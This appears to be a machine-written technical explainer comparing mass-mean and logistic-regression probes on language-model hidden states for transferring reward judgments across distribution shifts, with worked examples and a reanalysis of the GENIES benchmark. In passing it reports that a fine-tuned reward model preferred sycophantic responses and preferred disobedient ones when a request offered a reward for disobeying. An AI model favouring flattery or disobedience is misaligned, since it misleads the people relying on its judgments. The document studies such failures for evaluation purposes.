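# Mass-Mean and Logistic-Regression Probes for Reward Transfer Under Distribution Shift

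## What are mass-mean and logistic-regression probes, and what is reward transfer?

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input into a single score. For a language model, the score might indicate whether a statement is true or how good a response is. Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes are both linear probes, with one weight for each number. A mass-mean probe's weights are the average of those numbers over good examples minus their average over bad ones. Logistic regression instead finds the weights by optimising them to fit the examples' labels.

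Reward transfer means building a scorer of response quality on one kind of data and using it to rank responses in another kind. People mostly want this when they cannot reliably label the second kind. Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes can be about equally accurate on the data used to fit them and still behave differently on other data.

### Hidden states, probes and reward models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer takes the current vector, performs computations on it and adds the result back. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model whose hidden states each hold 2,048 numbers.

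A response has many tokens and a model has many layers, so anyone building a probe must choose which hidden state represents the response. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis et al., 2024) reviews how researchers make this choice. Most use the last token, though some pick another token by hand or use several. Some choose the layer by hand, and others choose it by the probe's accuracy. A few use the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between tokens, instead of the whole hidden state. These choices can all change a probe's accuracy, so a fair comparison of two probes must make the same choices for both.

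The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by its weight and adds up the results. This score is the dot product w·h, where w is the vector of weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

Reward models, which developers use to train language models and to choose among candidate answers, have the same last step. The standard kind, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it, computes the reward of a response as u·h, where u is a list of trainable weights called a linear head. Training usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair of responses is

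−ln σ(r(better) − r(worse)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is small when the better response gets a much higher reward r. Developers normally update the whole network along with u, which changes the hidden states, whereas a probe leaves the network frozen. With the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. Comparing a mass-mean probe with a fine-tuned reward model therefore varies both the rule for finding the weights and whether the network can change, so a mass-mean probe that beats the fine-tuned model might not beat a logistic-regression probe.

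### Source, target and three kinds of shift

Researchers build a probe on one set of data, the source, and test it on different data, the target. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, illustrate the reason for doing this with two instructions. People can easily judge a response to a request for a healthy grocery list, but they would struggle to judge a response to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research". A developer might therefore train a judge only on examples like the grocery list, where the labels can be trusted, and hope that it also works on the research. Expense is another reason to train on easy examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) notes that hard data is generally noisier and more expensive to collect.

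It is hard to check whether reward transfer has worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot directly measure generalisation on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. Experiments therefore use stand-in target tasks for which the researchers have correct labels but withhold them from the probe. The results are indirect evidence about tasks where no such labels exist.

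Three kinds of shift recur in this work.

- **Difficulty.** Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5.
- **Topic.** Clymer and colleagues trained a judge on responses to Python programming tasks and tested it on questions about US history.
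- **Framing.** In another of their tests the skill stays the same and the setting changes: the source has ordinary mathematics questions, and in the target the model must write a fictional character who is supposed to be good at mathematics.

Apart from the choice of probe, studies disagree about how well training on easy examples generalizes to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reports that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, using methods that included linear classifier heads. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that transfer falls significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty widens. A probe that transfers across a small difficulty gap may therefore fail across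 a large one.

Distribution shifts harm probes partly through nuisance features, which are properties other than the one being judged, such as length or topic, that also affect the hidden states. Clymer and colleagues built a simple example in which the better response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. A probe that had learned to detect brevity would score very well on the source and rank the target responses backwards.

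### The two recipes

Both recipes begin alike. Run the frozen model on each labelled source response and store the hidden state at the chosen layer and token. For a mass-mean probe, two steps remain:

1. Average the hidden states of the good responses to get μ₊, and those of the bad responses to get μ₋.
2. Subtract: w = μ₊ − μ₋.

This w is the mass-mean direction, also called the difference in means. There is no optimisation and no penalty to set.

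For a logistic-regression probe, give each good response the label y = +1 and each bad one y = −1, then find the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the n examples. Each term is close to zero when the score is large in magnitude and has the right sign, and it grows when the score is wrong. An optimiser starts from some initial weights and adjusts them until the total stops falling. The last part is the L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. Hidden states have so many dimensions that a probe can often separate the training examples perfectly, and without the penalty the optimiser could then lower the loss forever by scaling up the weights. The researcher chooses the penalty strength λ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*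 and set it to 10⁻³. The mass-mean and logistic-regression directions usually differ because only logistic regression takes into account how the examples spread around their averages.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with good responses at (4, 1) and (2, 3) and bad ones at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The good average is (3, 2) and the bad average is (1, 1), so subtracting the bad from the good gives a mass-mean direction of (2, 1). The dot product of each state with this direction gives scores of 9 and 7 for the good responses and 4 and 2 for the bad ones.

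Li and colleagues had earlier used the name "mass mean shift" for a vector intended to make a model answer more truthfully when added to the outputs of selected attention heads as it writes. The vector points from the average state for false answers to the average state for truthful ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. Using the weights of a trained logistic probe as the vector instead raised the score only to 34.8%. The experiment tested steering a model's output, so it gives no direct evidence about ranking responses.

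Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same vector to classify statements as true or false and called the method mass-mean probing. They also used the name for a covariance-corrected version, which multiplies the vector by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This correction yields linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical classifier. Clymer and colleagues kept the older name, Mass Mean Shift, when they applied the method to reward judgments.

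### Ranking pairs and labelling single responses

To rank responses A and B, take the difference of their hidden states and project it onto the direction. If w·(h_A − h_B) is positive, A wins. The dot product distributes over subtraction, so

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B,

and projecting the difference gives exactly the same answer as scoring each response separately and subtracting. In the toy case, let A have the state (3, 0) and B the state (1, 3). They score 6 and 5, a difference of 1. The difference of their states is (2, −3), which also scores 1. An intercept makes no difference here either, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels.

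Clymer and colleagues used a variant in which they computed a separate direction for each of 48 attention heads, took the cosine similarity between each direction and the corresponding difference h_A − h_B, and averaged the 48 values. For a single head, the cosine has the same sign as the dot product, so both rank A and B the same way. The rankings match only approximately when many heads are averaged, because each cosine divides the dot product by the length of h_A − h_B, which varies from pair to pair.

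The identity also lets us build a linear probe from either pairs or single responses and use it in the same way. Both give the same mass-mean direction, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages. Logistic regression can learn different weights from the two. Kirin tried both kinds of training for logistic regression on a public set of conversations in which a person had chosen one of two replies. The probe trained on differences picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, and the probe trained on single replies did so in 60.8% of the same pairs, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

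However, Kirin's single-reply probe was right only 54.9% of the time when labelling replies one at a time. Labelling is harder in this data because "preferred" means only that a reply was chosen over the other reply in its pair, and a rejected reply in one conversation may be better than a preferred reply in another.

Labelling also requires a threshold above which a response counts as good, which ranking does not need. Logistic regression provides one through its intercept, but the mass-mean method does not. Von Rütte and colleagues keep the mass-mean direction and then fit an intercept by logistic regression, while Marks and Tegmark subtract the average from the data and set the threshold at zero.

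After a distribution shift, a probe's threshold can mislabel examples even though its direction still ranks them correctly. In the toy case, a sensible threshold is 5.5, halfway between the average scores of the two classes, and it labels A good and B bad. If a new topic adds (3, 0) to every hidden state, A scores 12 and B scores 11, so both count as good, but A still ranks above B.

### Four measures of success

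**Accuracy** is the share of correct decisions. For pairs, Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct decision, so a probe that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 4 and gets 26 wrong has an accuracy of 72%. For single items, accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the direction.

**AUROC** needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two true statements score 9 and 6 and two false ones score 7 and 2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is stricter than pairwise accuracy in one respect, because it compares examples across different questions, while pairwise accuracy compares only two responses to the same request.

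Clymer and colleagues devised **differential elicitation**, defined as (S − Z)/T, to measure reward transfer. S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. Z is the zero-shot accuracy, which they get without training by choosing the response to which the language model assigns the higher probability per token. T is the accuracy of the best available method when it can be tuned on target data. With S = 72%, Z = 60% and T = 96%, differential elicitation is 12/96, or 12.5%. The maximum score depends on Z and T, and in this example even a probe that matched tuning on the target would score only 37.5%. A positive score doesn't prove that a probe has learned anything, because random guessing beats the zero-shot choice when that choice is usually wrong. On the shift from shorter to longer responses, random guessing scores 52%.

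**Performance gap recovered (PGR)** places a probe's AUROC between a weak floor and a strong ceiling:

PGR = (AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Mallen and colleagues used PGR on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". Their floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's erroneous labels, and their ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap. PGR becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. On their questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so even a fairly good AUROC of 0.85 gives a PGR of −1.

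## Why do the two probes find different directions in the same data?

The mass-mean probe points along the line between the two class averages, while logistic regression also takes into account how the hidden states spread around those averages. When they spread more in some directions than in others, the logistic-regression probe usually tilts off that line, away from the directions with the most spread. With enough data, this makes it more accurate than mass-mean on the source data.

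### A nuisance feature at an angle

Marks and Tegmark explain the difference with a hypothetical case. A model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature varies from statement to statement, but in the same way among true statements as among false ones.

The difference of means recovers the truth direction here because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. But the truth direction is not orthogonal to the unrelated feature's direction, so a false statement with a lot of that feature can score higher than a true statement with little of it. Logistic regression lowers its loss by tilting away from the unrelated feature's direction, so its weights no longer point along the truth direction.

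In a two-dimensional example, good responses have an average hidden state of (1, 0) and bad ones (−1, 0). A nuisance feature, such as how technical the topic is, moves the states along (0.6, 0.8) with a variance of 4, and random noise adds a variance of 0.25 in every direction. Both are Gaussian. The mass-mean direction is (1, 0), and logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty gives (1, −0.68). Both directions are rescaled to have a first coordinate of 1, which changes no ranking.

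| | Mass-mean, (1, 0) | Logistic regression, (1, −0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, good and bad | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Score variance from the nuisance | 1.44 | 0.01 |
| Score variance from noise | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Total score variance | 1.69 | 0.38 |
| Source accuracy | 78% | 95% |

Each class has the same average score under both probes because the second number averages zero in both classes, so its weight can't affect the averages. The weight does affect the spread. The nuisance direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the mass-mean direction, (1, 0), so it adds 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 to the variance of the mass-mean scores. Its dot product with the logistic direction is only about 0.05, so it adds much less to the variance of those scores. The mass-mean scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, which puts each class average 0.77 standard deviations from the threshold at zero. The logistic-regression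 scores have a standard deviation of 0.61, so each class average is 1.63 standard deviations from the threshold.

Logistic regression leaves some of the nuisance in place. The direction (1, −0.75) would remove all of it, but the larger second weight would add more noise, lowering accuracy from 94.8% to 94.5%.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive the size of the tilt for image classifiers, using almost the same example with a nuisance variance of 1. For a nuisance of variance v along the unit vector (p, q), and noise of variance s², their calculation gives the direction

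(1, −v·p·q / (s² + v·q²)).

The tilt is zero if p or q is zero. When p is zero, the nuisance is at right angles to the wanted feature, so projecting onto (1, 0) already removes it. When q is zero, the two lie along the same line, so changing direction can't reduce one without reducing the other.

At angles in between, the tilt can be very large. If the nuisance ran along (0.96, 0.28) and its variance were much larger than the noise variance, the logistic direction would approach (0.28, −0.96), 74 degrees away from the wanted feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves more generally that the direction in which a model stores a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction from which a probe reads it. But the two must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1.

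### Theorem F.1

Marks and Tegmark's Theorem F.1 gives the logistic direction for any number of dimensions. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. If both classes are Gaussian with the same S, and data is unlimited, then logistic regression's weights point along

S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is also the direction that LDA uses. Marks and Tegmark prove it by changing to coordinates in which the spread is equal in all directions. Another proof follows the reasoning of the example. Place the class averages at m and −m, with the threshold at zero.

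1. The score w·h of a good response is Gaussian, with mean w·m and variance wᵀSw. A bad response's score has mean −w·m and the same variance.
2. The logistic loss curves upwards, so an unusually low score for a good response costs more than an equally unusual high score saves. With the mean fixed, more spread therefore raises the average loss, as Pahde and colleagues prove.
3. The best w must then have the smallest variance wᵀSw among all weights with the same w·m. Calculus gives the condition that Sw is proportional to m, so w is proportional to S⁻¹m.

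*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) uses the same argument to reach the same direction for a wider family of losses.

In the example, S has the rows (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81). Its inverse is 1/1.0625 times the matrix with rows (2.81, −1.92) and (−1.92, 1.69). Multiplying the inverse by the mean difference (2, 0) gives (5.29, −3.61), which points in the same direction as (2.81, −1.92).

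The theorem as printed also fixes the length of w at 1. In general, the formula is exact only without that restriction, because limiting the length acts like a penalty and changes the direction of w.

The two probes find the same direction if the spread is equal in every direction or if the mean difference lies along one of the spread's principal axes. In both cases, S⁻¹ only rescales the mean difference.

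*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the mean difference a pattern, because it shows how the hidden state moves when the concept changes, and the classifier's weights a filter, because they show how best to detect the concept. The terms come from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), which drew the same distinction for classifiers of brain recordings. Ranking responses is a detection task, so the filter should do better on the source distribution whenever there is enough data to estimate it. The pattern better shows where the model represents quality, but only if the nuisance features are independent of the label. If good responses are also longer on average, the mean difference includes length.

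### Source data that a probe can separate perfectly

Theorem F.1 assumes unlimited data from overlapping classes. But when a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, Marks and Tegmark say logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

We can see this in the example by removing the noise and letting the nuisance take only the values 2 and −2, which keeps its variance at 4. The good responses are then at (2.2, 1.6) and (−0.2, −1.6), and the bad ones at (0.2, 1.6) and (−2.2, −1.6). The class averages are still (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The mass-mean direction, (1, 0), scores the good responses 2.2 and −0.2 and the bad ones 0.2 and −2.2, so a threshold of zero mislabels two of the four. The maximum-margin direction, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the nuisance and scores both good responses 0.8 and both bad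 ones −0.8.

The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, whereas every example contributes equally to the mass-mean direction. Moving a good response further from the boundary changes the class average but not the maximum-margin direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the result that Marks and Tegmark rely on, which is that logistic regression trained by gradient descent without a penalty converges to the maximum-margin direction on separable data. The convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction. Soudry and colleagues also note that a penalised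 fit reaches the maximum-margin direction only as the penalty shrinks to zero. A typical probe is trained with a penalty and a limited number of steps, so on separable data it moves toward the maximum-margin direction but stops before reaching it.

### The penalty joins the two probes

Write the penalty as (k/2)‖w‖², so that k is twice the λ in the earlier formula for the loss. At the minimum, the penalty's pull towards zero balances the pull of the examples:

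k·w = (1/n) Σ σ(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)) yᵢhᵢ.

The σ term determines how much each example influences the probe's direction. It is near 1 for examples the probe confidently misclassifies and near 0 for examples it confidently classifies correctly.

If k is very large, w must be close to zero. With balanced classes, every score is then also close to zero, and every example pulls with the same strength, σ(0) = 1/2. The average of yᵢhᵢ is half the mean difference, because each class supplies half of the examples. So

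w ≈ (1/k) · ½ · ½(μ₊ − μ₋) = (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4k).

Logistic regression with a heavy penalty therefore becomes a mass-mean probe with very small weights. If the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, the direction is the same for unbalanced classes, but the factor of 1/4 becomes the product of the two classes' shares of the data.

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the balance equation also gives the directions in between:

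w ∝ (S + rI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where r = k/β.

Here I is the identity matrix, and β is the average of σ(z)σ(−z) over the scores z, which is at most 1/4. When r is small, S dominates and the direction is that of Theorem F.1. When r is large, rI dominates and the direction is that of the mean difference. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) proves a similar result for ridge regression, which fits the labels by penalised squared error. The penalty is equivalent to adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the within-class spread.

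In the two-dimensional example the formula reduces to the direction (2.81 + r, −1.92). Solving for r at several penalties gives these results:

| Penalty k | Direction, rescaled | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | (1, −0.68) | 95% |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.56) | 94% |
| 1 | (1, −0.27) | 86% |
| 10 | (1, −0.04) | 79% |
| Approaching infinity | (1, 0) | 78% |

Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from zero weights on balanced classes, every example has equal weight in the first step, which goes exactly along the mean difference. Later steps turn towards the unpenalised solution. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, on separable data that meets a further condition, the angle between the gradient-descent path and the penalty path shrinks to zero. It also gives a counterexample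 in which the distance between the paths grows without limit.

Fel and colleagues connect the two probes differently, by finding the direction that maximises R²·V^γ, where R is the correlation between score and label, V is the variance of the score, and γ sets how much the variance counts. Setting γ to 0 gives the direction of Theorem F.1, and setting it to 1 gives the mean difference. For values in between, the solutions again have the form (S + rI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so varying γ from 0 to 1 gives the same directions as varying the penalty. As γ increases beyond 1, the direction turns towards the one along which the data vary most, regardless of the labels.

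Any finding that logistic regression performs worse than mass-mean therefore applies only to the penalty or penalties tested. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used λ = 10, while Mallen and colleagues used 10⁻³. The two values are hard to compare because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the hidden states and on whether the software sums or averages the loss.

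The study with λ = 10 also standardised the hidden states, giving each dimension a mean of zero and a variance of one. This changes the direction that logistic regression approaches as the penalty grows. In the original units, that direction is the mean difference with each entry divided by its dimension's variance, which is already a crude covariance correction.

A change of units affects the two probes differently. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying one coordinate of every hidden state by γ also multiplies its entry in the mean difference by γ, but divides its unpenalised logistic weight by γ. They count this against logistic regression because its weights turn away from the concept direction. For ranking, though, it is an advantage because the change in the weight cancels the change in the coordinate and leaves every logistic score the same, whereas the coordinate's contribution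 to a mass-mean score grows by a factor of γ².

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a difference of means beat logistic regression on the style of medical text furthest from the training text, and attributed this to the L2 penalty tying the logistic probe too closely to its training data. But a stronger penalty moves the logistic probe towards the difference of means, so if the penalty was responsible, it was more likely too weak than too strong.

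On some datasets, the L2 penalty hardly affects a probe's accuracy. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the L2 setting of a hallucination probe from 0.001 to 10, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.8%. This is weaker evidence that the penalty hardly affects the probe's direction, since two quite different directions can have similar AUROCs on one dataset and different ones on another.

### How far apart are the directions in real networks?

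*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two directions at each layer of two language models. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and the two-dimensional example has a cosine of 0.83. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, which the paper attributes to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen. By Theorem F.1, however, both probes find the same direction even for heavily overlapping classes if the spread is equal in every direction, so overlap alone is not enough to make them differ. The spread in Qwen's honesty data was presumably also uneven in a way that let the logistic-regression probe separate the classes better by tilting away from the mass-mean direction.

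*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested for this tilt directly in Llama-3.1-8B, using probes built to tell whether the model would follow the user or the system prompt when their instructions conflicted. It plotted each probe's score against the largest remaining source of variation. The mass-mean score changed with that variation, while the logistic and covariance-corrected scores did not. The non-orthogonal feature argument predicts this difference, but each plot used a different layer, which may explain some of it.

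Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images, so they could compare directions with a known one. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and recorded how each image's hidden state changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the mean difference was closer to the direction of this change than a linear classifier's weights were, but the linear classifier's weights separated the images better. The first finding is less surprising than the second, because the change is itself a difference between hidden states with and without the concept.

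Sampling error also makes the two directions differ. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its topics into halves, built a direction from each half, and measured how well the two agreed. For English text, using the last token, agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic weights in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in a larger one. For Yoruba text in the smaller model, neither method was reliable (0.11 and −0.02). The study used only one penalty, and the gap might be different with another. Still, if two logistic probes for the same concept agree only moderately with each other, some of their disagreement with the mass-mean direction must be sampling error rather than a useful response to a nuisance feature.

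Sampling error can even reverse the two probes' ranking on the source distribution. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) analyses a high-dimensional setting where increasing the ridge penalty always helps, so the averaging estimator, which is the limit of an infinite penalty, classifies better than ridge regression with any finite penalty. The 95% in the two-dimensional example depends on logistic regression having enough data to learn S accurately, and a few hundred examples are not enough for a probe with 2,048 weights.

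### What pairing cancels

Reward data usually comes in pairs, with a better and a worse response to the same request. Write the hidden states of pair i as

hᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + m + eᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ = cᵢ − m + eᵢ⁻,

where cᵢ is everything that the two responses share, such as the topic, and the e terms are what is particular to each. The mass-mean direction, being also the average of the paired differences, is then

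(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = 2m + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻).

The shared part cᵢ cancels exactly, however few pairs there are and however much the topics vary, whereas in unpaired data it cancels only on average. Suppose the nuisance in the two-dimensional example is a property of the request, so both responses in a pair have the same amount of it. With 50 good and 50 bad responses to unrelated requests, the nuisance would typically shift the mean difference, whose true length is 2, by 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8). With 50 pairs, the nuisance would not shift it at all, and the noise would shift it by only about 0.1 in each direction.

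Pairing responses can also remove the reason logistic regression tilts. Fitted to single responses, logistic regression gives (1, −0.68) because the topic still shifts the scores. In the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, the only variation left is noise, which is equal in all directions, so logistic regression fitted to them gives (1, 0), the same as mass-mean. (1, 0) is now the better direction for ranking two responses to the same request, because the topic adds the same amount to both scores and the tilt only adds noise. The table gives the share of source pairs that each probe would rank correctly.

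| Nuisance feature | Mass-mean | Logistic, fitted to single responses | Logistic, fitted to differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both responses | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Independent in each response | 86% | 99% | 99% |

The second row applies to properties such as length or tone, which can differ between two answers to the same question. Pairing does not cancel these differences, and the tilt is as useful for ranking as for labelling. Logistic regression's advantage on source pairs therefore depends on how much nuisance variation lies within pairs. In Kirin's data, fitting to differences instead of single replies barely changed ranking accuracy, so shared content may have had little effect on the logistic direction.

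*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes differencing as isolating the behaviour, which is true only if nothing else differs consistently between the paired responses. If the better response is usually longer, the average difference will also reflect length, and averaging more pairs will not remove it.

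## Do mass-mean directions transfer reward judgments better than trained methods?

Mass-mean has beaten fine-tuning at reward transfer on one benchmark, GENIES, where it scored 12% on average and fine-tuning scored 4%. But almost all of that lead comes from two of the benchmark's 15 shifts. GENIES did not include a logistic-regression probe, and no published study appears to compare the two probes on preference data under distribution shift. Later studies compare one of the probes with another method, or compare the two without a shift.

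### The GENIES benchmark

Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset and a target dataset of paired good and bad responses. The shifts they call extreme change the task greatly, for example from cooking to mathematics. The others, which they call probing, test for a particular mistake, such as preferring a response because it flatters the user.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on up to 650 source examples per shift. The model often transferred well across extreme shifts but much worse across probing ones. For example, it often preferred a disobedient response when the request mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. They then picked 15 of the 69 shifts for the benchmark, looking for a varied set and for shifts on which standard fine-tuning transferred badly.

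They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes its original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. They also trained a new final layer that outputs the reward. LoRA still changes the hidden states, because the extra weights alter what each layer computes.

The paper chose the 48 attention heads for its mass-mean probe by training a logistic classifier on each head's output at the last token and keeping the 48 heads whose classifiers were most accurate on the source data. Logistic regression therefore contributed to the mass-mean probe only by selecting its heads. The paper doesn't report how well the 48 classifiers themselves rank the target responses, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the mass-mean probe.

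The table gives the main results. The first column is differential elicitation averaged over the 15 shifts. A method that did as well as tuning on the target data on every shift would score about 48%. The second column is accuracy when a method is built and tested on the same kind of data.

| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy without a shift | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 12% | 86% | 0.30 |
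| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 94% | 0.37 |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% | 0.01 |

LoRA was eight points more accurate than mass-mean without a distribution shift but scored eight points lower after one. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input, did no better than guessing after a shift.

Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a method assigns and how often it is right. Mass-mean's lower error is weak evidence in its favour because Clymer and colleagues fitted a logistic curve on source data to turn its scores into probabilities, whereas they took LoRA's probabilities directly from its rewards. Even random guessing has almost no calibration error, because it always gives a probability near 50% and is right about half the time.

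### Where the lead comes from

Clymer and colleagues also report differential elicitation for each shift. In the table below, "general" means a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions, and the last column is the mass-mean score minus the LoRA score.

| Source → target | LoRA | Mass-mean | Random guessing | Mass-mean's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short → long responses | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 | +0.63 |
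| General → sycophancy | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Low- → high-quality responses | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 | +0.13 |
| Pattern puzzles → US history | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| General → pattern puzzles | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| General → answers in Spanish | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| General → deliberately wrong answers | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 | +0.01 |
| History textbook → history fiction | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
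| General → rewards for disobeying | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Easy → hard instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Easy → hard programming | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| General → ranking puzzles | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics → persuasive comments | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| General → TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| General → survival and influence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

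LoRA leads on eight shifts and mass-mean on seven. Summed over all 15, mass-mean's net lead is 0.98, of which 0.63 comes from the shift to long responses and 0.33 from the shift to sycophancy. The other 13 shifts together contribute 0.02, and both methods average 10% on them.

Averaging all 15 rows gives 14.5% for mass-mean and 8.0% for LoRA, higher than the 12% and 4% in the paper's summary. The other methods' averages also exceed their summary figures, and the paper doesn't explain why. Mass-mean leads LoRA either way. Its lead across the rows averages 6.5 points, but varies so much between shifts that the standard error is 4.9 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because eight of the shifts share a source, so their results all come from one mass-mean direction and one fine-tuned model.

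Mass-mean leads LoRA by more than 0.10 on four of these shifts, while LoRA never leads by more than 0.10. If this pattern held more widely, mass-mean would help avoid large failures even if it were no better on a typical shift.

On the shift from short to long responses, LoRA seems to have learned to prefer shorter responses. Its score of zero means it was no more accurate than the zero-shot choice, which is nearly always wrong there. Mass-mean scored 0.11 above guessing, or about 60% accuracy, so it avoided the length bias but was still not very accurate. The three other GENIES methods that read frozen activations scored between 0.45 and 0.60 on the same shift, also close to guessing. Leaving the network frozen may therefore have mattered more than taking a difference of means.

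For some targets, Clymer and colleagues also report the zero-shot accuracy Z and the target-tuned accuracy T. From these, the accuracy after transfer is Z + (T × differential elicitation). The table gives this accuracy for four targets that share the general source.

| Target | LoRA | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 42% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | 64% | 55% |
| Rewards for disobeying | 50% | 49% |
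| Deliberately wrong answers | 10% | 11% |

LoRA's failure on sycophancy depends heavily on the source data. When Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on pattern puzzles instead, it reached 94% accuracy on the same target. Accuracy also rose sharply when they kept the general source but replaced about six of its 650 examples with ones from the target. On the shift to long responses, however, the model still preferred short ones even when 10% of its training examples came from the target.

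Clymer and colleagues say that mass-mean is near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. The six appear to be persuasive comments, high-quality responses, deliberately wrong answers, TruthfulQA, survival and influence, and rewards for disobeying, since mass-mean scores at most 0.05 above random guessing on each. LoRA scores that low on five shifts. The persuasive comments are a doubtful test of either method, because the labels record which of two online comments got more votes, and a student who checked 23 of the pairs agreed with only 14 of the labels.

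### How much depends on the benchmark's choices

Choosing shifts on which LoRA transferred badly favors every other method. If two methods are equally good on average but fail on different shifts, keeping mainly the shifts where the first failed will make the second look better.

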